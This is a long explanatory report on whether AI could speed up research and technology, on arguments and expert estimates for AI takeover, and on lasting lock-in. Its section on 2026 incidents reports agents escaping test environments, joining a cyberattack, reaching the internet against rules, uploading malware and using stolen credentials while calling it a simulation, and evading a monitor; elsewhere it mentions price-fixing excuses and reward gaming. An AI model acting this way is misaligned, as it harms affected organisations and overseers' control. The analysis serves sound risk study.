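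Researchers estimate r from the history of particular kinds of software. In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho found values of about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for computer vision. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used a central estimate of 1.2 for AI software and a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They put the chance that automated research would produce more than three years' worth of AI progress in one year at about 60%, and the chance of more than ten years' worth at about 20%. MacAskill and Moorhouse, who belong to the same research group, Forethought, put the chance that the loop would accelerate at about 50%.

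The range is wide partly because AI companies hired more researchers and bought more computers at the same time, so it's hard to tell which produced the gains. If the extra computers produced much of them, adding researchers alone has a smaller effect than these estimates imply.

### Are the good ideas running out?

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, thinks the whole scenario rests on implausible assumptions about growth. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he criticises the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He argues that this claim needs strong evidence because very few things grow at an accelerating rate for long, and he finds little in the best-known philosophical defences, by David Chalmers and Bostrom. Chalmers, for instance, relies on the premise that a more intelligent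 system can design proportionately more intelligent successors, which is close to assuming that r stays at 1 or above.

Thorstad's main example of diminishing returns is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. By the 2010s, each doubling took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, because people had already found the easier ideas.

This is a fair objection to anyone who assumes that smarter machines must produce ever faster progress. It has less force against the model above, because r already includes the rising difficulty of ideas. An r of 1.2 means software improves fast enough to more than offset that difficulty. A critic needs to argue that r is below 1 or soon will be, and Stockfish shows this is quite possible.

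Thorstad also points out that huge increases in computing power tend to bring modest improvements in performance. The playing strength of chess programs has risen by roughly equal steps while their computing power multiplied, and Epoch AI's index has risen in a straight line while the resources behind it grew exponentially. But points on an index do not translate simply into usefulness. A model that can be left alone for a week might score only a few points higher than one that needs constant correction, and could be worth far more.

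MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument doesn't require machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Most of their calculation treats progress in AI as growth in the number of researchers of fixed ability. Even if Thorstad is right about the singularity, a very large workforce of merely competent AI scientists could still speed up technological change tenfold. His argument about bottlenecks is a stronger reply to this version of the claim.

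### What AI cannot speed up

The Stanford economist Charles Jones has developed the argument about bottlenecks in the most detail. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), he, Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones showed that when an economy needs many different tasks, essential tasks that are hard to improve can hold back growth however productive the others become. For example, farming employed a large share of American workers in 1900, and its productivity then rose enormously. Because people only want so much food, farming now accounts for less than 1% of American output, and further large gains in farm productivity barely affect the total.

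If AI makes 80% of the work on a research project instantaneous and leaves the other 20% unchanged, the project goes five times as fast. A tenfold speed-up is possible only if the work that AI does not speed up, such as clinical trials, construction and committee meetings, takes up no more than a tenth of the original time.

Software already shows the effect. A 2026 analysis by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, discussed in *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026), found that AI increased the lines of code programmers wrote more than tenfold. Software releases, which are themselves only a step toward something people want to use, rose by about 30%, according to a September 2026 article from MIT Sloan.

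MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that average progress could still reach a century in a decade despite slow drug trials and no new particle accelerators, provided that mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation move quickly enough. They also argue that when experiments are scarce and thinking is abundant, it becomes worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human work to designing each experiment and analysing its results. To allow for laboratories and equipment, they estimate that the amount of thinking would have to increase by a further factor of 3.7, which they round up to ten. This brings the required increase to 10,000-fold over the decade, still far below the ten-million-fold increase in their conservative scenario.

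These replies work better against some bottlenecks than others. Better design can make an experiment more informative, but it can't make a five-year drug trial finish in six months. The estimate of 3.7 also assumes that extra thinking can always partly make up for missing equipment, which Jones's argument calls into question.

In the longer run, the authors expect machines to remove the physical bottleneck too. They suggest that AI could direct robots to build factories, including factories that make more robots. In a toy calculation, a set of automated factories can reproduce itself in two years but spends a quarter of its time making other goods, so the number of factories doubles about every two and a half years. Growth stays slow in ordinary economies because additional machines still need people to work with them. That limit would disappear if robots could do nearly all of that work.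 But the robots first have to become as dexterous as people and cheap enough to make in bulk, so a tenfold speed-up that depends on them would come later than one that needs only software.

AI research itself is limited by computing power. Researchers have to train models to find out whether an idea works, so even a million AI scientists might spend most of their time waiting for chips. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tested this with ten years of data from four AI companies in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In their basic model, thinking can substitute for computing power. In another, which accounts for the growing size of experiments near the frontier, progress requires both, and the loop of AI improving its own software would stall. They could not settle which model is right with data from only four companies.

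### From under 1% to a century in a decade

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won the Nobel prize in 2024, made the best-known sceptical estimate of AI's effect on the economy. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he multiplied the share of tasks that AI would affect by the average cost saving on those tasks. He estimated that about 20% of tasks in the American economy were exposed to AI, and that firms would find it worthwhile to automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. With an average saving of about 14% on these, productivity would rise by about 0.66% over the decade. He thought even this was probably too high, because the early evidence came from tasks that were easy for AI to learn.

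Later estimates are mostly higher. In 2025 the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, forecast that AI would make American productivity and output 1.5% higher by 2035. Economists at the OECD estimated that AI would add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the rich countries most exposed to it. Anthropic estimated 1.8 points a year for the United States, based on how much time its model Claude seemed to save in 100,000 conversations. The company assumed everyone would adopt AI within a decade and models would not improve, and it did not count the time people spend checking the results.

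MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast is far larger. They expect a century's worth of ordinary progress within a decade, which in their model multiplies productivity by about three and a half. The forecasts differ so much because they address different questions. Acemoglu asked how much firms would save by using AI of roughly the kind that existed in 2024 for some existing tasks, and he did not expect AI to transform science within ten years. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask what would happen after AI could do nearly all the thinking in research.

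Acemoglu's figure is therefore poor evidence against a technology explosion. It is also out of date, since the models of 2026 can do much that he left out. But his method is still a useful check on enthusiasm, because anyone who expects AI to transform the economy has to estimate what share of the work it will do and how much it will save. In the short run, firms' slow adoption of new tools keeps both low.

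### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI companies now publish data on how their researchers use agents, AI models that carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. In September 2026, OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* that its agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person in its research organisation. It also said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days.

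The number of hours that agents run is a poor measure of what they achieve, so OpenAI used another AI system to judge whether they had succeeded, leaving out cases where the outcome was unclear. By its follow-up report in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, agents were completing 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human help, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures along with OpenAI's caveat that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave agents. If they learned to choose tasks that suit agents, success would rise even if the agents were no better.

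The results also varied greatly by type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time when they monitored training runs for problems, but only 25% when they wrote the code that serves models to users. This unevenness fits Jones's argument. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks. It also says that computing power may matter more as other obstacles are removed.

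Ideas may be one such bottleneck. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers complained about the agents' judgement. When asked about certain ideas behind the model GPT-6 Astra, they credited people with them, but they said the company's agent Codex had helped produce key insights for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their lead.

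Anthropic reports a similar pattern using different measures. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company added to its systems in May 2026, and the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real gain. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much as they would without AI, which the company thinks is also somewhat too high.

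Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the program run faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast on average. In another test, a group of AI agents worked on whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's results and the best possible ones in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

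Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments when one of its researchers had chosen badly, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, judged the answers. The best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time five months later. That improvement is more informative than either score. Because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the person had made a poor choice, the scores don't show that Claude has better judgement than its researchers.

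Anthropic thinks progress could speed up even if AI lacks good judgement. Breakthroughs such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, are years apart, and most of the advance in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If AI does nearly all of that work, each person can direct far more of it. This argument is plausible for steady improvement of existing methods, but such AI would help less if those methods stopped working and somebody had to think of a new one. Anthropic includes that possibility among its scenarios but considers it unlikely.

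Both companies were measuring their own products, which is a reason to give an outside check more weight. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up the company's work. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on staffing, computing power and the performance of released and unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

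They estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate on clearly defined tasks, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, which would mean AI's help alone had made progress roughly 1.7 times as fast. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

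The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. It fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. One possible reason for the drop, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. The estimate also lacked a comparison group working without AI. Outsiders can't check the reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Anthropic's public position in August was that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (quoted in Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026).

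The gains shrink as they get closer to the final result, from eight times as much code to perhaps four times as much output, by the staff's own estimate, and about twice the rate of progress. Jones's arithmetic can produce the same pattern. If AI makes two-thirds of the work four times as fast and doesn't speed up the rest, the whole job goes twice as fast. To reach tenfold, AI would have to take over much of the remaining third, and the tests of judgement suggest that it has begun to do so.

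A doubling could happen whether r is above or below 1, because people still direct the research and partial automation would speed it up at first. Better evidence that r is above 1 would be a pace that keeps rising once AI does nearly all the work, without a matching rise in computing power.

Faster AI research is also different from faster technological change in general. Outside AI, the clearest case of AI speeding up research is mathematics, as MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument would predict, because a mathematician needs no laboratory. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a large set of results from an internal model, many of them with formal proofs. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. People can find an error in a proof within a day, but a drug that an AI system designs in an afternoon still needs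 years of trials.

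## Could AI end humanity or take power from it?

AI can settle the long-run future only if some of its effects are permanent. Human extinction would be permanent, and losing control to machines might be. People who worry about these outcomes think that machines with unintended goals could take over, that someone could make a weapon with AI's help, or that people could gradually give up control over decisions and be unable to get it back.

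### Takeover by misaligned AI

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith divided the takeover argument into six premises. He was then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. His argument concerns systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they would gain from having power over people. He asked what would happen by 2070 and gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

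| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause great damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% |
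| Some of this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Changing each 40% to 60% would alone raise the product to about 12%.

After five years of rapid progress, the table's 65% looks low for the premise that such systems will be possible by 2070. But raising it to 95% would only increase the original total to 7.5%. Most of the disagreement is about whether developers can make such systems safe and, if they can't, whether people could still stop them. Some philosophers also reject the last premise, because whatever replaced humanity might be wiser and more numerous.

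Carlsmith argues that losing control of capable machines with the wrong goals would differ from an ordinary accident because the machines would work against the people trying to stop them. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread. Others compare humanity's position to that of chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on a more intelligent species. Carlsmith finds the comparison suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. They also had no influence on how humans turned out, whereas people can shape the machines they build.

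### Do most goals give a machine reason to seek power?

The claim that misaligned systems would seek power relies on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that some things are useful for almost any goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's example is that you can't fetch coffee if you're dead. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) repeats the example but adds that survival would be useful only for as long as the errand takes. The worry is about machines that have much broader goals and could use money, computers and influence for years.

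In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a mathematical version of the idea. They showed that, in a wide class of environments, the best strategy for an agent with randomly chosen rewards usually keeps its options open. Shutdown closes off nearly all options, so most of these agents would do better to avoid it.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replies that such arguments show that power would help with most goals, but not that most agents will pursue it, let alone that they will pursue it until humanity has permanently lost control, as the takeover argument requires. Money would help Thorstad with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. A dangerous machine would have to care so little about such things that it would accept humanity's ruin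 to gain power.

Thorstad grants that training often produces goals that nobody intended. One simulated agent, rewarded for having few dry tomatoes in sight, put a bucket over its head. But a misaligned system need not be dangerous. Nobody would need to fear one that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea, for example. Thorstad thinks the more alarming examples involve very simple systems or imaginary ones. Russell, for instance, imagined a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer quickly and gives everyone tumours so it can run more trials. When Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

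That is weak evidence, because a model can give the right answer about ethics and then act differently. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Fable 5 found excuses for fixing prices in a business test, although it had earlier called price-fixing unethical. But Thorstad's main point still holds. Many agents misbehave a little without trying to take over the world, so anyone who expects a takeover needs a further argument.

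Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, represents our ignorance of an agent's goals by supposing that they are random, and assumes that the agent chooses whatever has the highest expected value given those goals. He finds "an element of truth" in the claim that power is useful to most such agents. But often nobody can say which option gives an agent more power without knowing what it wants. For example, a newspaper and a chemical factory are useful for different things. The claim is then little help in predicting what the agent will do. It is more help when the agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, because an agent with that much power could bring about almost any outcome it wanted. So a weak system's restraint may be poor evidence of how the same system would behave if it were strong enough to gain that much power.

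These results also leave out how developers make AI. They train models on human writing and then reward behaviour they like, which could produce far safer goals than choosing them at random would. But this training could also go wrong. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading.

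### The incidents of 2026

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) found no public example of an AI system seeking power in this way. Since then, developers have disclosed dozens of cases of AI agents exceeding the limits set for them, and several of agents attacking real organisations.

In July 2026 thousands of OpenAI's agents escaped the closed environment where the company was testing them. Hundreds joined a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI stopped training for two weeks and tightened its controls. On 20 September another agent, which was not supposed to have internet access, found a way to send questions to a public chatbot, and OpenAI again paused the training of its most advanced models. Kahn took the second escape as a sign that the earlier improvements were insufficient (*OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its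 AI agents escaped*, 2026). *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (Forkast, 2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said that the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment" (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, Axios, 2026).

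Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examined four incidents in which a Claude model broke into real systems during a hacking exercise. Each time, the instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

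The model's written reasoning repeatedly described all this as a simulation. Anthropic at first largely accepted these statements and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It changed its view after rerunning parts of the episode with altered evidence. Clearer signs that the systems were real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been willing to risk harm to finish a task.

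These could be early signs of the failure that Carlsmith described. The models caused harm that nobody wanted. Mythos 5 looked for accounts, credentials and money because they would help it complete its exercise, which is instrumental convergence on a small scale. Anthropic's tests before release had shown no sign of misbehaviour this severe. One type of monitor Anthropic has since built would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated.

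They could also be ordinary engineering faults. Somebody had set up the tests wrongly, and the models then did the kind of hacking they had been told to do. Each model worked alone on its assigned exercise and did not try to hide its actions. One, an internal research model, stopped its attack when it realised that the target was real, but in most reruns it kept going. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 scenario, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, reports that the company's most advanced training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds.

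Anthropic's models reached the internet because of a configuration mistake, but that mistake doesn't explain why Mythos 5 carried on despite strong evidence that its targets were real. That behaviour counts against Thorstad's hope that models which understand human values will respect them. It is much weaker evidence of a coming takeover, which would probably require aims that outlast a single task and a willingness to deceive overseers. Anthropic found neither in its four cases, and the damage was far below Carlsmith's trillion dollars. But it is worrying that OpenAI's agents escaped again only a month after the company announced better controls, because Carlsmith's argument depends on people failing to correct such problems in time.

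### Weapons made with AI's help

An AI system that did exactly what its user asked could still cause a catastrophe if the user wanted to kill as many people as possible. The system would have to provide expert help with a weapon, most plausibly a biological one. The user would also need the materials and practical skill to make it, and defences would then have to fail almost everywhere.

People try to misuse AI systems. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It covers seven kinds of harm, including biological misuse.

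The weakest part of the argument is the step from a terrible disaster to an existential one. A weapon might kill billions and still leave enough people in remote places to rebuild. Very few people want to kill everyone, including themselves, and most of those who do could never run a weapons programme. Better AI makes that inability less of a safeguard, because a small group could do what once required a state.

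### A gradual loss of influence

Power could also pass to machines without an attack or even a decision. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue this in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes their view that the danger may come from many social systems, "each individually moving away from human influence and control".

A company that replaces its managers with AI might cut its costs, and its competitors would then have to do the same. Governments might also replace officials and soldiers. Governments now need people to work, pay taxes and fight, which gives the public some power over them. If AI made people unnecessary for these purposes, governments and companies would have less reason to care what people wanted. This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

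The argument's weak point is that people would have time to react. They would still have votes, property and courts for much of the process, and a change that took decades would be hard to miss. The argument succeeds only if competition is so strong that no country can safely hold back, or if people are so content with the results that they don't object until it is too late. The outcome might also be permanent rule by the few people who own the machines, in which case most people would lose power to other people rather than to AI.

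### How likely do people think it is?

Toby Ord gave the best-known estimates in *The Precipice* (2020). They are his own judgements of the chance that each danger causes an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years.

| Source of risk | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| All natural hazards | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
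| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Unforeseen dangers from human activity | 1 in 30 |
| Other dangers from human activity | 1 in 50 |
| Total, including smaller items | 1 in 6 |

AI accounts for more than half of the total. Ord warned that any of these figures could easily be three times too high or too low.

The largest survey of AI researchers had similar results. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences, and reported the answers in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The researchers asked one group how likely AI advances were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5%, and the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high figures. Another group gave a median of 10% for the same outcome resulting specifically from human inability to control AI. Many respondents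 evidently had no settled figure in mind, since the narrower outcome can't be more likely than the broader one that includes it.

Results also depend on who answers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts know little about the main ideas in AI safety, so some may be dismissing arguments they haven't encountered. Audiences that choose to hear about the subject tend to give higher estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that when organisers put nearly the same question to people arriving at a public event at Harvard, the median answer was around 50%.

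The gap is much larger between AI specialists and superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events over short periods. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought both groups together in a four-month tournament that rewarded accuracy and persuasive argument. By the end, according to Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)*, the specialists put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% and the superforecasters put it at 0.38%. The groups differed in more than expertise. Among the experts, 42% had attended effective altruism meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

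Their record so far doesn't show whom to believe. The superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so. But *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, by the organisers at the Forecasting Research Institute, found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions about various risks, all resolved by mid-2025.

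The institute later asked 22 people from opposite sides to try to find out why they disagreed. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%. The groups were much closer on the next thousand years, with the worried group giving a 40% chance that AI would severely harm humanity and the sceptics 30%. Much of their dispute was therefore about timing, which matters for the claim that the present is decisive.

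Since then, the two camps' forecasts of AI progress have converged. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did. If superforecasters still think catastrophe is far less likely, it is probably because they disagree with experts about what capable AI would do to the world.

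The Forecasting Research Institute's newest figures on catastrophe come from May and June 2026. Its panel considered events in which AI kills more than a tenth of the people alive within a five-year period. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave this a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid, with AI able to match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The figures aren't directly comparable with Ord's, because humanity could recover from losing a tenth of its people, and a takeover that killed no one would not count.

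Christiano's estimates of November 2026 are far higher. He heads the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and had recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, though he was speaking as a private citizen. He opened a lecture series in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he meant that AI systems would "call the shots" and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). A week later he put the risk over the next year at "more like" 10% than 1% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He thought it would be significantly higher if developers raced ahead without precautions. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026) reports that his three-year figure is close to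 50% if AI companies take no proactive steps.

His figure for a single year is about the same as Ord's for a century. He gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slows down, and according to *Paul Christiano* (Patel 2026), he thinks no single current method is more likely than not to keep such a system under control. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2050 could agree with him about how hard control is and still think a takeover in 2027 very unlikely.

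Other well-known figures in AI disagree even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of the chance of "doom" from less than 0.01%, by the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Some use the word to mean extinction, while others include any permanent loss of power.

Weather forecasters learn from records of thousands of past days, but nobody has a comparable record for the end of humanity. These estimates summarize what people believe after weighing arguments, and averaging them doesn't turn them into measurements. Some are also partly forecasts of what people will choose to do, so a warning might later look mistaken because companies acted on it.

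Still, the estimates give some support to the claim that extinction or a lasting loss of control is a real possibility. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% is 38 times Ord's figure for all natural hazards combined. But the estimates don't justify much confidence about how likely it is, and a reader who found the sceptics' reasons more convincing could reasonably put the probability well below 1%.

### Could AI make people safer?

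AI might also protect humanity from other dangers. It could help scientists detect a new disease and develop a vaccine sooner, or help engineers find weaknesses in vital computer systems before attackers do. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", in which AI gives the people who protect computers an advantage that may not last.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, experts' median forecast is that tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria will kill 500,000 people in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, compared with 1.65 million if it is slow. That would be a large gain for health, but these diseases do not threaten human survival.

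By Ord's estimates, all the dangers other than AI add up to about seven percentage points of risk this century. If building AI carried a 10% chance of catastrophe, it would leave humanity worse off by 2120 even if it removed all of those other dangers. The case for building it might look better over a longer period, because engineered pandemics could threaten every later century, whereas the danger of creating superintelligence might arise only once.

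The 2026 panel's answers suggest that experts expect little protection of this kind. With rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%. AI accounts for 10 points of that, leaving about five for everything else. With slow progress, the median expert attributed roughly 30% of the total risk to AI. If AI's 2% is 30% of the total, the total is about 7%, which again leaves about five points for everything else. Subtracting medians is crude, but these figures show no sign that faster AI would make other catastrophes less likely.

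## Could what is decided in this period last for good?

In the fourteenth century the Black Death killed between a third and half of everyone in Europe, yet the population eventually recovered. The effects of most large events also fade, or mix with so many others that after some centuries nobody can say what difference the events made. If AI follows this pattern, it could dominate this century and matter very little to anyone alive in a million years.

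In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill sets three conditions for an effect not to "wash out". It must be path-dependent, meaning that it could easily not have happened if earlier events had gone differently. It must last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime. And it must make the future predictably better or worse. Writing probably fails the first condition, because several peoples invented it independently. A chance meeting between two peasants in 1400 may have changed who is alive today, but it fails the third condition because nobody could have known whether that change was for the better.

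Lock-in is a strong form of path-dependence. The most detailed account of it is *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do essentially any intellectual work a person can.) By their definition, a feature of the world becomes locked in when most of the uncertainty about its long-run form disappears. A locked-in society could still go through booms and busts for ever, as long as only a narrow range of futures remained open to it.

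### Extinction and what might follow it

MacAskill thinks even human extinction might not end civilisation for good. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would more likely than not evolve high intelligence and rebuild civilisation while the Earth was still habitable. If none did, he gives roughly even odds that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe. If both chances are 50%, human extinction would have a 25% chance of leaving the region without a civilisation. Someone who expected the replacements to be as good as human civilisation should then value preventing extinction about 75% less than if nothing would replace us.

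These figures are guesses, because intelligence of this kind has evolved only once as far as anyone knows. Parfit thought humans were probably alone, in which case no aliens will come.

A takeover by misaligned AI probably wouldn't leave the universe empty either, because the machines could build a civilisation of their own. Calling that a permanent disaster means judging that their civilisation would be worse than ours. MacAskill argues that anyone willing to make that judgement has no strong reason to avoid similar judgements about human futures, such as whether a world dominated by the United States would go better in the long run than one dominated by China. A critic could reply that any two human futures are much more alike than a human future and a machine one. MacAskill allows for this but thinks human futures could still differ greatly in value.

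### An AI that enforces a constitution

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think AI could keep an institution going for far longer than any has lasted so far. Their central claim, quoted by Schliesser (2022) in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, is that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and enabled it to defend itself, it "could pursue its agenda for at least millions of years". MacAskill describes the same mechanism using the example of a hegemon, meaning a country, company, alliance or world government that has unmatchable military power and wants to keep some constitution in force indefinitely.

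The hegemon first trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to aim to enforce it. This assumes that developers can give a very capable machine exactly the goal they intend, which nobody can reliably do today. It also assumes that the text gives clear answers in situations its writers never imagined. Mythos 5 interpreted the evidence about its targets in a convenient way, and an AI that interpreted a constitution like that would soon be enforcing different rules.

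Next, the hegemon gives the AGI the means to enforce the constitution. The AGI might run the government itself. Alternatively, every military and police robot might obey the constitution, ask the AGI about unclear cases, and watch for anyone building armed machines with other loyalties. The scheme could fail if someone hid such a project, or if an intruder found a flaw that all the loyal machines shared.

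The hegemon then stores copies of the AGI in many places. If the system regularly compares the copies, it can restore any that differ from the rest, a technique called error correction. Suppose each of ten copies independently has a 10% chance of being destroyed each year, and the system replaces lost copies annually. The chance of losing all ten in the same year is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. Over a billion years, the chance of this happening is about 10%. But this calculation assumes that the copies are lost independently. If a single event could destroy every copy, and had a one-in-a-million chance of happening each year, the system would probably not last more than a few million years.

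Copying protects only the stored file, however. The running AGI has to keep learning as the world changes, and its goals may shift as it learns. The proposed remedy is to load the original version from time to time and have it check its successors. MacAskill compares this to letting the Supreme Court ask the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what they meant, rather than only interpret the text they left. The remedy works only if the original can understand successors that know far more than it does, and if they can't deceive it.

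The economist Robin Hanson doubts that immortality brings stability. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), he points out that firms, cities and nations can live indefinitely but often change their values, and that software "consistently rots" even though copies of it don't age. These examples show that a thing can survive without keeping its purpose. They are weaker evidence about a system built to resist change, because people usually alter software deliberately, or stop maintaining it while everything around it changes.

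Finally, the regime needs protection from outsiders. The philosopher Schliesser objects that the claim he quotes depends on near-agreement among the great powers, which he calls utopian. This is a good objection if governments are supposed to set up the institution together, but it doesn't apply to a hegemon that wins power by force or through a technological lead. MacAskill also thinks that two rival countries could bind themselves to a treaty by building it into all their military and police machines, if each could inspect the other's AI well enough to verify its loyalty, which nobody can yet do.

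### How a short reign could become a long one

A government would not need all of this technology at the start. MacAskill imagines leaders who can secure their power for only ten years, but use that time to secure another twenty, then forty, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

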